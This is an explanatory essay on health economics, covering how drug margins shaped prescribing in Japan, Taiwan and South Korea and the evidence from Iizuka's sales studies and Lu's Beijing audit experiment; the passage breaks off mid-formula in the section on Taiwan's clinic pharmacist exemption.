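# Separating Prescribing from Dispensing in South Korea, Taiwan and Japan

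## Why does it matter who sells the drugs a doctor prescribes?

Prescribing means deciding which drug a patient should take and ordering it. Dispensing means supplying that drug and receiving payment for it. In most Western countries, a doctor writes the prescription and the patient takes it to an independent pharmacy. In Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, doctors did both jobs for most of the twentieth century. Patients got their drugs at the clinic, and the doctor made money on each sale. All three governments eventually began shifting dispensing to pharmacies, Japan gradually from the 1970s, Taiwan from 1997 and South Korea in 2000. This change is usually called the separation of prescribing and dispensing, or simply separation.

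### The drug margin

In all three places, a public insurer pays for most medicines at a reimbursement price that the government fixes for each drug. The clinic buys the drug from a manufacturer or wholesaler at whatever price it can negotiate, and keeps the difference between the two prices, called the drug margin. In *Interest Groups' Influence over Drug Pricing Policy Reform in South Korea*, Chung and Kim describe how far this margin shaped the Korean trade in medicines before 2000.

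Take an invented drug. The insurer pays 100 for a course of it and the doctor buys it for 80, so the margin is 20. What the doctor earns from drugs in one visit then depends on the prescription:

- No drug: 0.
- One drug: 20.
- Three drugs of this kind: 60, at a cost to the insurer of 300.
- One dearer drug, with a reimbursement price of 300 and a purchase price of 210: 90, again at a cost to the insurer of 300.

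So a doctor can earn more by prescribing more items or by picking items with wider margins. A high price alone does not raise the doctor's profit. If a drug costs the clinic 295 and is reimbursed at 300, the clinic earns only 5, a quarter of what it earns on the cheap one. This is one reason dispensing doctors do not always favour famous brands. Eggleston (2009), in the *Introduction* to a book on drug policy in Asia and the Pacific, notes that many small makers of generic drugs thrive in such systems because they leave doctors and hospitals generous margins.

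Manufacturers can widen the margin by charging clinics less. If the maker of the hypothetical drug cuts its price to clinics from 80 to 60, the margin doubles and the insurer still pays 100. The insurer gains only if officials notice the discount and lower the reimbursement price, which neither the maker nor the clinic wants. According to Chung and Kim, South Korean companies often asked buyers to report false purchase prices to hide the discounts. In return, the buyers got rebates (money or benefits for choosing a company's product), including trips abroad.

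### Why patients rarely object

A patient who goes home with three drugs where one would have done usually has no way of finding out. Economists call this kind of purchase a credence good, which is one whose quality, and the need for it, the buyer cannot judge even after using it. *The Economics of Credence Goods*, by Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, contrasts such goods with petrol, which everyone understands, clothes, which a shopper can inspect before paying, and wine, which a drinker can judge by drinking it. An antibiotic for a cold is different, because the cold goes away in any case and the patient cannot tell whether the drug helped. Car repair has some of the same trouble, but the customer can at least look at the part that the mechanic took out, as Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006) point out in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*. The seller of a credence good can overtreat,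 undertreat or charge for more than the buyer received (Sutter 2023). Doctors who earn a margin on the drugs they prescribe are tempted mainly to overtreat.

Supplier-induced demand is demand that exists because the expert who supplies a service also advises the client to buy it. Eggleston (2008), in *Incentives in China's Healthcare Delivery System*, sets the benchmark as the amount of treatment that a fully informed patient would choose when paying the whole bill. Whatever the doctor recommends beyond this amount is induced. Insurance complicates the definition because even a fully informed patient will want somewhat more treatment when someone else pays for most of it. Economists attribute that extra to the patient and only the amount beyond it to the doctor. The two are hard to separate in practice, since a claim sent to an insurer lists the drugs and not who wanted them. In South Korea,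 both suppliers and patients seem to have contributed to overuse. Kim and Ruger (2008), in *Pharmaceutical Reform In South Korea And The Lessons It Provides*, write that doctors and pharmacists there gave excessive doses of antibiotics to raise their profits and also because patients expected them.

Insurance also matters because it removes much of the patient's reason to ask questions. In Eggleston's model the patient pays a share θ of the bill and can afford at most W, so the bill can't exceed W/θ. If useful treatment takes up Q of that, the room left for useless treatment is W/θ − Q. In an invented example, a patient can afford 100 and needs treatment worth 60. Without insurance (θ = 1), the doctor can add at most 40 of unneeded drugs. With insurance that leaves the patient a fifth of the bill (θ = 0.2), the ceiling on the bill rises to 500 and the room for unneeded drugs to 440. Few doctors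 would go near that ceiling, and they may hold back for their patients' sake or for fear of losing their business. Eggleston cites an estimate from Japan in which dispensing doctors gave up some margin to spare their patients expense. But a patient who pays a fifth of the bill still has much less reason to complain than one who pays all of it.

### How selling drugs became a normal part of a doctor's work

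Eggleston argues against treating the dispensing doctor as a relic that Europe outgrew earlier, and the historical part of her account is persuasive. In the herbal medicine of China, Japan and Korea, patients visited a doctor mainly for the remedy, and doctors often explained little. By custom, diagnosis was a humane service that doctors should not charge for, so they made their living by selling medicines. They also had a commercial reason to mix their own. No patent protected a good formula, but doctors could keep it secret by preparing the medicine themselves, perhaps with the help of relatives, instead of writing the formula down for an outside druggist.

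Buying from the doctor also gave the patient some protection. Eggleston retells the story of a Chinese official who wrote in 809 that he had taken a prescription to a local market, bought the ingredients and felt worse after taking them. His doctor examined the dregs and found that one of the medicines was a piece of taro. Some patients in China were therefore filling prescriptions away from the doctor even then, so doctors did not always sell the drugs they prescribed.

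To explain why the habit lasted, Eggleston treats it as an institution, by which she means a set of rules and expectations that keeps producing the same behaviour. Patients who have always received medicine from a doctor come to see a visit without medicine as a failed visit, and a second trip to a pharmacy as a nuisance. The longer this goes on, the more a change seems to cost them. In her model doctors go on dispensing as long as

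P²/2 < Ω + T

where P is the largest amount of demand that doctors can induce, Ω is the cost of making and enforcing rules on separation, and T is the extra trouble to patients of going to two places. The square comes from a convenient assumption about the cost of effort, and little hangs on it. The directions of change are what count. T grows with every generation that lives with dispensing doctors. P grows as medicine acquires more and costlier drugs, and it jumps when insurance spreads, for the reason in the numerical example above. Once P outgrows the other two, separation is worth its trouble.

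The model therefore predicts reform some time after a country insures everyone. Japan reached universal coverage in 1961, South Korea in 1989 and Taiwan, with its National Health Insurance, in 1995, and separation came later in all three. This is weak support because nobody has measured T or Ω, the delay ranged from about two years in Taiwan to over a decade in the other two, and a theory built with these countries in mind ought to fit them. According to Kim and Ruger, South Korean officials first discussed separation in 1963. Public health insurance began there only in 1977, so the idea of reform did not have to wait for insurance, even if the potential savings later made reform urgent. The model also leaves out politics. Eggleston's later version, *Prescribing Institutions*, which appeared in condensed form in 2012, gives interest groups and government finance a larger role.

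In Japan, letting doctors dispense drugs at least partly caused the shortage of pharmacists that people often cite as the reason doctors had to dispense. The government tried separation long before the country had anything like universal insurance. According to Liu (劉), in *葫蘆裡賣什麼藥*, the outline of a talk on pharmacies under Japanese rule, the medical regulations of 1874 brought in a Western system and forbade doctors to dispense anything but traditional herbal medicines. Ten years later the government gave way, citing "different social conditions" and Japan's heritage of herbal medicine, and let private practitioners dispense again. Of the 29 pharmacy schools that opened in the Meiji era (1868–1912), 20 closed after this revision.

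Private practitioners controlled the Great Japan Medical Association from its founding in 1916, and it lobbied to keep the revised rule. Tan (2022), in *Picturing the Politics of Pharmaceutics*, follows the pharmacists' continued campaign against the rule through professional conferences, newspapers and the Imperial Diet, Japan's parliament, up to 1937, when they had still not won.

Taiwan, a Japanese colony from 1895 to 1945, took over the Japanese rules, but the colonial government offered no training in pharmacy and no licensing examination. By Liu's figures, the island had 13 legal pharmacists in 1912 and 257 in 1942, when it had 2,070 pharmacies, so most pharmacies cannot have had a pharmacist of their own. At the end of 1990, according to Taiwan Review's *Pill Pushers In A Pique* (1991), registered pharmacists still ran only 45.3 per cent of Taiwan's 13,700 pharmacies, and amateurs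 who rented a pharmacist's licence ran the rest. Insurance also hurt pharmacies, because it covered medicines from a clinic but not from a pharmacy. Business at rural drugstores fell by 30 per cent within a month of the start of farmers' insurance in July 1989.

In South Korea, doctors dispensed drugs and pharmacists also prescribed them. Pharmacists listened to symptoms, made a diagnosis and sold the remedy, and for decades many Koreans went to them first. People could buy almost any drug without a prescription, apart from a few substances such as opiates. A Korean reform would therefore have to take dispensing away from doctors and prescribing away from pharmacists.

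### Low fees and the margins that made up for them

By the time governments began to consider separation seriously, they already depended on the drug margin themselves. South Korea is the best documented case. Kim and Ruger explain that the government set low fees for treating insured patients to win public support for the new insurance, and that clinics and hospitals made up the lost income by selling drugs and by charging freely for services the insurance did not cover. A study that Chung and Kim cite found that the average insured fee in 1997 covered about 65 per cent of the cost of care. The fee for a normal delivery in 1998 was about US$33. Private clinics and hospitals, which supplied some 90 per cent of care, had to accept these fees because the government required them all to join the scheme.

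In the example of the invented drug, suppose a visit costs the clinic 100 to provide and the fee is 65, leaving the clinic 35 short. At a margin of 20 per drug, selling one drug does not close the gap, but selling two does. A doctor could therefore prescribe the second drug just to cover the cost of the visit, without being greedy.

According to Chung and Kim, the government knew this and let it continue because raising fees would have been unpopular. Most Koreans thought doctors were rich and did not believe that they lost money on patients, while drug pricing was too technical for most people to follow. The arrangement held for about twenty years. Then civic groups close to the new government of Kim Dae-jung, who took office in 1998, published an estimate that the margins cost up to about 13 per cent of spending on medical treatment, or US$1.06 billion. That figure came from campaigners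 for reform, and the 65 per cent figure suited the doctors, so neither should be treated as exact. Both suggest, however, that a government that takes away the margin must expect doctors to ask for the money back through higher fees.

In 1991, Taiwan's Labor Insurance Bureau paid a clinic US$7.50 for an average visit, of which US$3.80 was for seeing the doctor, US$0.70 for preparing the prescription and US$3.00 for medicine and sundries. Taiwan Review reports that the bureau expected doctors to want double their rates if they lost the drug income, and pharmacists to want more as well. Without a reliable estimate of drug waste, nobody could tell whether reducing it would save enough to cover the higher fees.

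Hospitals in China also came to rely on drug sales. According to Eggleston's paper, the state share of hospital revenue fell from about 60 per cent in the early 1980s to 8.2 per cent in 2003, and by 2006 the average hospital got 41.5 per cent of its income from selling drugs.

### What reformers wanted from separation

Reformers wanted to remove doctors' financial incentive to prescribe too many drugs, and to have a second professional check each prescription before the patient takes the drug. South Korea's government hoped for both, and also expected that fewer unnecessary and incorrect prescriptions would reduce total health spending.

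A pharmacist's check would be useful even if every doctor were honest, because doctors make mistakes and a pharmacist can catch a wrong dose or two drugs that should not be taken together. Eggleston's 2009 introduction makes this point and adds that the benefit grows when doctors vary widely in skill and patients cannot see the difference. Before the reform, Taiwan's small clinics often had no one to do the checking, and pharmacists complained that the doctor's spouse frequently made up the prescriptions. Doctors replied, fairly, that the benefit of a second check depends on the skill of the person doing it. In a government test in 1986, most of the 450 pharmacists who took part failed to handle sample prescriptions properly. The head of the pharmacists' association blamed lack of practice, and he may well have been right, since the clinics did most of the dispensing.

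There are also good reasons to let doctors both prescribe and dispense. Patients make only one trip, no information is lost between the doctor and a pharmacist, and a doctor who does both may learn faster from the results. Some countries that otherwise separate the jobs let doctors dispense where patients live far from a pharmacy, although this risks excessive or needlessly costly prescribing (Bodnar 2023, *Financial incentives and prescribing behavior in primary care*). Eggleston concludes that theory cannot determine which arrangement is better and that the answer has to come from evidence.

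The word "separation" covers two different things, and much confusion about the reforms comes from mixing them up. Separation of roles means that one party prescribes and another dispenses. Separation of income means that the prescriber gains nothing from the sale. A clinic that hires a pharmacist and keeps the margin has separated the roles but not the income. The same is true of a doctor who sends patients to a pharmacy next door and takes a share of its profits, or one who dispenses nothing but accepts rebates from a manufacturer. Income can also be separated without separating roles. If the insurer pays a dispensing doctor exactly what the drug cost, the doctor still does both jobs but, on paper at least, earns nothing from the drug. Removing the profit motive requires separating income, while the pharmacist's second check of the prescription requires separating roles, and probably also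 a pharmacist who does not depend on the doctor for a living.

### How to measure what a reform did

Drug spending was rising in all three places for reasons unrelated to who dispensed the drugs, such as ageing populations, new drugs and wider insurance. A researcher who only compared spending before and after a reform would wrongly attribute that growth to the reform, or miss a saving because the growth masked it. Many studies therefore use a method called difference-in-differences, which compares the change in a place with the reform to the change over the same period in a place without it.

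Suppose drug spending per visit goes from 100 to 104 in a city with a new rule and from 100 to 112 in a similar city without one. Judging by the second city, spending in the first would have risen by 12 without the rule. It rose by only 4, so the estimated effect of the rule is a reduction of 8. This estimate assumes that spending in the two cities would have changed by the same amount if there had been no rule. Researchers can check whether it did so in the months before the rule, but they cannot check whether it would have done so afterwards.

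Taiwan introduced its rule region by region, so researchers could compare cities with the rule to cities without it over the same period. South Korea made the change on a single day, which left very few unaffected places for comparison and makes its results harder to interpret.

### The three reforms in outline

Jeong (2009), in *Pharmaceutical reforms*, calls South Korea's separation compulsory and Japan's "arbitrary", meaning that each doctor could choose. Taiwan's was compulsory but could be avoided. The lawyers Park, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Life Sciences 2026*, confirm that the Korean rule is still in force and still applies only to outpatients. Hospital pharmacies may dispense to inpatients.

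| | Date | Legal means | Main exemption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | Gradually, from the 1970s | No ban; fees and drug prices that make outside dispensing more attractive | None needed, since doctors may still dispense |
| Taiwan | From March 1997, region by region | Clinics must send prescriptions to outside pharmacies | A clinic that employs a pharmacist may go on dispensing; hospitals keep their pharmacies |
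| South Korea | 1 July 2000, nationwide | Doctors may not dispense to outpatients, and pharmacists may not prescribe | Hospital inpatients; injections |

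## Did doctors prescribe for profit when they sold the drugs?

Reforms usually change rules, fees and prices together, so it is hard to isolate the effect of the drug margin. Several economists instead checked whether prescriptions followed the margin while doctors were still selling drugs. Some used sales and insurance data from Japan and Taiwan. Others ran experiments in China, where hospitals sold the drugs their doctors prescribed.

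National spending figures cannot show whether doctors prescribed for profit. *Experts' Agency Problems* (Iizuka 2001) cites an estimate that the average Japanese consumed $277 worth of medicines in 1990 and the average American only $128. But according to figures in Ogura and Hagino, drug spending per outpatient in 1993 was almost the same in Japan (43,533 yen) as in France (43,375 yen), where pharmacies dispense drugs. Japanese doctors may also have used drugs where American doctors would have operated. Japan's total medical spending was 7 per cent of national income in 1997, half the American share.

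### How Japan's price rule created the margin

From 1992 the Japanese government revised its reimbursement prices every two years by a formula:

new reimbursement price = last wholesale price + last reimbursement price × allowance

Officials used surveys to estimate the wholesale price, which is the average price clinics and hospitals paid. They meant the allowance to cover the cost of handling and dispensing drugs. It started at 15 per cent and had fallen to 10 per cent by 1997.

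If a drug has a reimbursement price of 100 and clinics buy it for 80, their margin is 20. With an allowance of 15 per cent, the new reimbursement price is 80 + 15 = 95. With an allowance of 10 per cent, it is 80 + 10 = 90. If clinics still pay 80, their margin falls to 15 or 10.

The maker can restore the margin by cutting its own price again. With the reimbursement price at 95, it has to charge clinics 75 to bring their margin back to 20. At the next revision, the reimbursement price drops to 75 + 14.25 = 89.25. This made drugs cheaper for the government, and by its own count the price cuts lowered drug spending by 8.3 per cent between 1992 and 1997.

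The formula never removes the margin, however. If clinics keep paying 80, the reimbursement price settles at about 94 with the higher allowance and about 89 with the lower one, so they keep earning 14 or 9 on each sale. Discounts were also slow to affect reimbursement prices. According to Ogura and Hagino, officials used wholesale prices that were almost eighteen months old and then fixed the new reimbursement prices for two years. Iizuka puts the average doctor's income from the margin at $43,000 in 1996, though later changes shrank it.

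### What the margin did to the choice of blood-pressure drugs

The government did not publish what clinics paid, so Iizuka used the formula to calculate it from the reimbursement prices. If a reimbursement price falls from 100 to 95 and the allowance is 15 per cent, clinics must have been paying 95 − 15 = 80. He did this for more than 40 blood-pressure drugs from 1991 to 1997. On average, a day's treatment had a reimbursement price of 190 yen and earned the clinic 31 yen, but the margin ranged from 4 to 70 yen.

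He chose these drugs partly because patients take them for years, which gives them time to talk to other patients and change doctors. That should discourage doctors from prescribing for profit, so he expected his results to understate the problem elsewhere. This is plausible, but a patient who needs a drug for life is also especially profitable to put on a high-margin product.

In the raw figures for 1997, drugs with low margins sold better. Norvasc, a popular calcium blocker, earned clinics 15 yen per day of treatment and sold 430 million days. Captopril, an older drug of another type, earned them 33 yen and sold 51 million. But Norvasc was also about half the price, and doctors may have thought it the better drug. No two drugs differ only in their margins, so comparing their raw sales is not a fair test of whether doctors prescribed for profit.

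Iizuka therefore built a model of the doctor's decision. For each patient, the doctor scores every blood-pressure drug and the option of prescribing none, then picks whichever scores highest. A drug's score rises with its quality and its margin and falls with its price. Iizuka's measures of quality included side effects, the number of doses a day and the number of conditions for which the government had approved the drug. He then calculated how much weight doctors must have put on quality, price and margin to produce the sales he observed.

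He let the weight on price differ between two groups of patients. Patients under 70 paid 10 to 30 per cent of the cost of their drugs, while those over 70 paid a fixed sum of about $5 a visit, whatever the doctor prescribed.

A drug's reputation is harder to account for, because companies can sell a drug that doctors admire without offering much of a discount. High sales then go together with low margins, which makes the margin seem to matter less to doctors than it does. Iizuka therefore relied on differences in margin that came from competition, since a company with many close rivals has to offer clinics better terms whatever its drug's reputation. This correction raised the estimated weight that doctors put on the margin to about two and a half times its uncorrected value.

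The correction would fail if companies crowded into a type of drug because they already knew doctors would like their product. Iizuka replies that a new drug takes ten to fifteen years to develop, so companies commit themselves long before they can know its reputation. He also checked the result using only the changes in each drug's price and margin over time, which removes lasting differences in quality from the comparison, and found that doctors still favoured drugs with wider margins.

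The weights imply that, to gain one more dollar of margin, a doctor treating a patient under 70 would accept a drug that cost $3.93 more. Iizuka assumes that such a patient paid 20 per cent of the bill, so the patient would pay 79 cents of the extra cost and the insurer $3.14. For a patient over 70, the doctor would accept an extra cost of $40. The $40 figure is unreliable because it comes from dividing by a weight close to zero, but price evidently mattered very little to doctors when the patient did not have to pay it.

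The published version, *Experts' agency problems* (Iizuka 2007), still finds that the margin influenced prescriptions, but emphasizes that doctors responded more to what their patients had to pay than to their own profit. The draft's 79-cent figure already suggested this, since a doctor who will cost the patient at most 79 cents to gain a dollar values the patient's money more than his or her own. Insurers did not have this protection. Patients could leave a doctor who cost them too much, but Japanese insurers could not set prices or steer patients to cheaper doctors, and they had little reason to try because they did not compete for members.

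### How much would Japan have saved without the margin?

Iizuka also used his model to estimate what would have happened in 1997 if doctors had earned nothing from blood-pressure drugs and prices had stayed the same. In the 2001 draft, use falls by 14 per cent and spending by 21 per cent, from 478 billion yen to 378 billion. About two thirds of the saving comes from patients who no longer get a blood-pressure drug, and the rest from switches to cheaper drugs.

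The published estimate is lower, at a 15 per cent reduction in spending (Lu 2014, *Insurance coverage and agency problems in doctor prescriptions*), and this is the figure to use. The draft's 14 per cent fall in use also looks doubtful, because if spending fell by only 15 per cent in all, the fall in use and the switch to cheaper drugs cannot both have been as large as the draft reported.

The estimated fall in use also depends on how many people doctors could have treated. Iizuka estimated that 19.2 million people with high blood pressure visited a suitable doctor in 1996. When he assumed a fifth fewer, the draft's estimate of the fall shrank from 14 to 11 per cent.

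Iizuka warns that none of these percentages forecasts what a reform would do. Doctors who lost the margin might turn to other profitable treatments, drug companies might advertise more, and the government might change its prices. The estimates for a zero margin also extrapolate beyond the data, in which the smallest margin was 4 yen. In addition, the sales data did not separate drugs dispensed by doctors, about 80 per cent of the total in 1995, from those dispensed by pharmacies. Some of the prescriptions therefore came from doctors with nothing to gain, which probably made the margin's influence look weaker than it was for doctors who dispensed.

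In the draft's second simulation, the margin stays but doctors become as careful about cost with patients over 70 as with younger ones, and spending falls by 17 per cent. If the margin is also removed, spending falls by more than a third in total. These estimates come from the same draft model as the 21 per cent figure, so they may also be too high. Still, generous insurance for the elderly seems to have raised spending nearly as much as the margin did.

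### Brand-name drugs or generics?

The blood-pressure study included almost no generics. Iizuka (2012), in *Physician Agency and Adoption of Generic Pharmaceuticals*, studied them using better data, which tracked individual patients' prescriptions over time. Japanese doctors often ignored how much a generic would save the patient, which helps explain why they rarely chose generics. They did respond to differences between the profit margins on generic and brand-name versions.

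In this case the profit motive could favour the cheaper drug. Lu, discussing the article, notes that doctors who profited from the sale prescribed generics more often than doctors who did not, and that only doctors who profited responded to price when choosing between the generic and brand-name versions.

That is hard to reconcile with the earlier finding that doctors cared more about their patients' costs than about their own profit. Perhaps they compared prices among familiar brands but distrusted generics, which Iizuka's 2001 draft says had poorer safety records in Japan. Habit certainly played a part, because the 2012 article finds that doctors tended to repeat their earlier choice. It also finds that some preferred one version to the other. Where the two studies disagree, the later one deserves more trust because it used data on individual prescriptions, while the earlier one had only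 total sales.

Generics did not keep their advantage in margin for long, and the price rule suggests why. Iizuka explains in an appendix that a new generic got a reimbursement price of 70 per cent of the brand's. Suppose that the brand-name drug has a reimbursement price of 100 and costs clinics 85, while the generic has one of 70 and costs them 45:

| | Brand-name drug | Generic |
|---|---|---|
| Reimbursement price at entry of the generic | 100 | 70 |
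| Price to the clinic | 85 | 45 |
| Margin | 15 | 25 |
| Reimbursement price after one revision, at an allowance of 10% | 95 | 52 |
| Margin, if the clinic pays the same as before | 10 | 7 |

The generic starts with the wider margin but loses it at the first price revision because its maker gave the bigger discount. A doctor who prescribed whichever drug had the wider margin would switch to the generic, then switch back after the revision.

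In Taiwan, Liu, Yang and Hsieh (2009) studied the same choice for patients with diabetes whose doctors both prescribed and dispensed. They conclude that doctors and hospitals switched to generics mainly to earn the gap between the reimbursement price and the purchase price, and that they did not share the financial benefit with patients or the insurer. For example, if a brand-name drug is reimbursed at 100 and costs the clinic 90, while a generic is reimbursed at 95 and costs 65, switching to the generic saves the insurer 5 and raises the clinic's margin from 10 to 30.

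*Generic substitution, financial interests, and imperfect agency* (2013) describes two further patterns in Taiwan that fit this account. Doctors and hospitals were more likely to prescribe generics under a fixed total budget than when they were paid for each service. They also replaced cheap brand-name drugs more readily than expensive ones, which brought them more income. A growing share of generics therefore does not show that doctors are trying to save anyone money. The profit motive could also favour brand-name drugs. *Physicians as Double Agents in a Universal Health Care System* (2014), a conference abstract on diabetes drugs, concludes that Taiwan's doctors probably prescribed brand-name drugs more than necessary.

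Salaried doctors can also have a stake in drug sales. *Do drug price adjustment policies work?* (Chu, Liu and Romeis, 2010) reports that some Taiwanese hospitals paid doctors partly according to the revenue from the drugs they prescribed. Public hospitals in China did much the same, and researchers ran the most convincing tests of whether doctors prescribed for profit there.

### Experiments in Beijing hospitals

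Sales records do not show whether the doctor or the patient wanted a more expensive drug. An audit study can keep the patient's requests the same. Trained people visit doctors as patients and follow a script, and the researchers change one detail of the script to see whether the doctor behaves differently.

In *Addressing antibiotic abuse in China*, Currie, Lin and Meng (2014) used this method to separate the effect of doctors' profit from that of patients' wishes. Lu describes an earlier version of the study, in which testers went to Beijing doctors with mild flu-like complaints and no insurance. Most such patients should not get drugs. Doctors who expected to make the sale prescribed drugs worth an average of about 105 yuan (about $15). When testers said they would buy the drugs at an outside pharmacy, the cost fell by 63 per cent. Saying this reduced prescribing more than seeming well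 informed did.

The 63 per cent figure may overstate the effect of profit. The testers sounded worried about prices when they said they planned to buy the drugs elsewhere, so some doctors may have prescribed less out of consideration for them. Lu designed her own experiment to separate this consideration from the profit motive.

In the summer of 2010, she and an assistant visited top-rated hospitals in Beijing and posed as relatives of a man who lived in another region. Consulting a doctor for an absent relative is common in China. One of their two invented patients was a 66-year-old with newly discovered high blood sugar and high blood pressure, and slightly raised triglycerides, a type of fat in the blood. His triglycerides were too low to justify a drug under medical guidelines, so any doctor who prescribed one to lower them was overtreating him. The other patient was a 65-year-old whose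 blood pressure was still too high despite an expensive brand-name drug.

Lu varied two details at random. The tester told the registration desk either that the patient had government insurance or that he had none. Before the doctor wrote the prescription, the tester also said either that she would buy the drugs at the hospital or that the patient would buy them at a shop near his home. Hospitals could add 15 per cent to the wholesale price of a drug, and doctors' pay often depended on the revenue they brought in, so a sale somewhere else earned the doctor nothing. (China later banned the mark-up in public hospitals, a change that Fang, Lei and colleagues (2021), in *Physician-Induced Demand*, study.)

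The two women made 196 successful visits, 49 for each combination. Lu priced every prescription at the hospital's own rates, regardless of where the patient was supposed to buy the drugs.

| Lu's results | Insured, buying at the hospital | Uninsured, buying at the hospital | Insured, buying elsewhere | Uninsured, buying elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly cost of diabetes and blood-pressure drugs (yuan) | 425 | 299 | 325 | 307 |
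| Number of these drugs | 2.47 | 2.20 | 2.18 | 2.18 |
| Brand-name share of these drugs | 83% | 68% | 81% | 80% |
| Doctors who prescribed the unneeded triglyceride drug | 64% | 40% | 28% | 40% |

Prescriptions for insured patients who would buy at the hospital differed from the other patients' prescriptions in cost, number of drugs and unneeded treatment. Insurance added 126 yuan a month to the cost when the hospital sold the drugs, but only about 17 yuan when the patient bought them elsewhere, a difference that could easily be chance. If doctors prescribed more expensive drugs to insured patients out of kindness, because those patients could afford better treatment, they should have done so wherever the patient bought the drugs.

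Taking away the doctor's profit cut the monthly cost for an insured patient by 24 per cent but made no clear difference for an uninsured one. Lu explains that doctors who wanted the sale had to keep the prescription affordable for uninsured patients, who might otherwise not buy it, so they chose fewer brand-name drugs for them. Insurance removed that limit, much as in the model of insurance and unneeded treatment described earlier.

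Doctors may have drawn other conclusions from the remark about the shop near home, such as that a second doctor would look over the prescription or that a small-town shop might not stock the drug. Lu answers that nearly all the drugs she was prescribed were on the national list of essential medicines, and that Chinese patients with long-term illnesses need a new prescription every month, so other doctors see their treatment either way. Her best reply is that such concerns should also have changed the prescriptions of uninsured patients, but they did not.

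The experiment was small. Only the first patient had raised triglycerides, so each percentage for the unneeded drug is based on 25 visits, and 64 per cent means 16 doctors. Lu knew what she hoped to find and made about half the visits herself, though doctors prescribed much the same to her as to her assistant. The testers happened to see some doctors more than once. In 22 comparisons of the same doctor in different situations, the insured patient buying at the hospital got the more expensive prescription 15 times and the cheaper one 4 times.

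Even so, this is better evidence of the profit motive than any analysis of sales. Iizuka had to assume that his measures of quality and competition captured everything else that made a drug popular. Lu did not need that assumption, because she assigned the versions of the story to doctors at random and the patient's requests were the same in every version. Half of the doctors had no margin to gain, so she also did not have to guess what doctors would do without one.

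The experiments are less useful for predicting the effect of a national reform, because the doctors gave up the profit on only one patient and still worked in a hospital that earned part of its income from drug sales. About a third of the doctors with nothing to gain still prescribed the unneeded triglyceride drug, perhaps from habit or because they thought the visitor wanted it. A reform that ended drug income altogether might or might not change such habits over the years.

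The size of the effect also varied with the illness. It was 15 per cent for Japanese blood-pressure drugs, 24 per cent for Lu's insured patients and 63 per cent for flu-like complaints. Most patients with flu-like complaints needed no drugs, so doctors could prescribe almost none without neglecting them, whereas a diabetic needs treatment no matter who sells the drugs.

### Were patients better off with fewer drugs?

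None of these researchers measured patients' health, and Iizuka had sales figures but no blood-pressure readings. He estimated that doctors in 1996 gave drugs to 8.7 million of the 19.2 million patients they saw with high blood pressure. Guidelines recommended trying diet and exercise first, so many of the others may have been getting proper care. But some of the patients who lose their drug in his simulation could have needed it. The 2001 draft calls the simulated drop in prescribing overuse, which is correct only if doctors who earned no margin on drugs would treat the right people.

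Lu similarly assumes that most of the extra spending on insured patients is a loss to them. But her second patient's blood pressure was too high on his existing drug, and a more intensive prescription might have brought it down sooner. The triglyceride drug is a clearer case because she could compare the prescription with a guideline. A real patient would have risked side effects with no expected benefit. Antibiotics for a mild flu-like illness are worse because they also help bacteria become resistant, which can harm people who never took them.

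## What happened in Taiwan, where clinics could keep dispensing by hiring a pharmacist?

In 1993, before Taiwan had national health insurance, its legislature amended the Pharmaceutical Affairs Act to separate prescribing from dispensing. Starting two years after the insurance began, doctors could dispense only in urgent cases and in remote areas without a pharmacist. The insurance began in March 1995, so the deadline fell in March 1997. Pharmacists had campaigned for the amendment, and the two professions had not negotiated over it, according to *The Development and Adjustment Analysis of Physician-owned Pharmacy in Clinic in Taiwan* (Huang, 2017). Doctors held at least three large protest marches in 1997 and 1998. They could also point to the law on their own profession, which still set rules for labelling the medicines they gave to patients and so seemed to imply that they would keep dispensing.

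The government gave way on the main point with the on-site pharmacist exemption, which let a clinic keep dispensing if it employed a pharmacist. The doctor paid the pharmacist a salary and kept both the drug margin and the dispensing fee, the payment for the work of supplying a drug. Doctors argued that hospitals already employed pharmacists and that clinics should have the same right.

### Where the rule applied, and to which patients

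The insurance bureau introduced the policy in Taipei and Kaohsiung on 1 March 1997, added Taichung and Chiayi in March 1998 and covered most of the island by the end of 2000. It began in places with at least one pharmacy for every three clinics, so that patients could fill their prescriptions. *Moral Hazard and Economies of Scope in Physician Ownership of Complementary Medical Services* (Chen, Gertler and Yang, 2013) gives a different condition, one pharmacy for every 500 residents. This can hardly be right, because Taiwan had 21 million people and would have needed about 42,000 pharmacies, while only 3,898 had a contract with the insurer in 2004.

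A clinic without a pharmacist could still dispense to children under 3, people over 65, pregnant women and patients with any of a long list of acute problems. The list included poisoning, heavy bleeding and breathing difficulty, as well as severe headache, backache and toothache. Hospitals had always employed pharmacists, so the rule did not affect them.

### What a clinic lost by giving up dispensing

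For about 90 per cent of claims, the insurer paid clinics a flat NT$30 (about US$1) for each day of medicine, up to NT$100 a visit, rather than paying for each drug separately. A second drug therefore only added to a clinic's costs, and clinics could earn more by giving every patient a cheap drug. In the late 1990s, patients received drugs at about 97 per cent of outpatient visits in Taiwan.

By unofficial estimates, half of what the insurer paid clinics for drugs was profit. A clinic received NT$90 for three days of medicine, so its profit would have been NT$45, and it also received a dispensing fee of NT$10. A doctor who sent the patient to a pharmacy lost both, a total of NT$55. The government raised the consultation fee by NT$25 as compensation, which still left the doctor NT$30 worse off. It also raised the dispensing fee for outside pharmacies from NT$10 to NT$20 to persuade them to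 take on the work.

These fees also determine when separation saves the insurer money. The main early evaluation of the rule puts the break-even point at a fall of NT$25 a visit in drug spending, but this leaves out the pharmacy's higher fee. Suppose that the basic consultation fee is NT$200:

| Insurer's payments for one visit (NT$) | Clinic dispenses | Outside pharmacy dispenses, break-even case |
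|---|---|---|
| Consultation | 200 | 225 |
| Dispensing fee | 10 | 20 |
| Drugs | 90 | 55 |
| Total | 300 | 300 |

The insurer saves money on a prescription sent to a pharmacy only if drug spending falls by more than NT$35, not NT$25. *Application of Concentration Ratios to Analyze the Phenomenon of "Next-Door" Pharmacy* (Chen, Chou and Hwang, 2006) describes the compensation as a payment for each prescription filled outside the clinic. If that is right, the insurer pays neither the compensation nor a dispensing fee when the doctor prescribes nothing, and it saves the full NT$100 in drugs and dispensing.

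### How many patients made a pharmacist worth hiring?

A pharmacist costs about the same whether the clinic is busy or quiet, so hiring one pays only above a certain number of patients. In the model of Chen, Gertler and Yang, that happens when

N > F / [π₁s₁(w₁\*) + π₂s₂(w₂\*) − π₂s₂(w₂′)]

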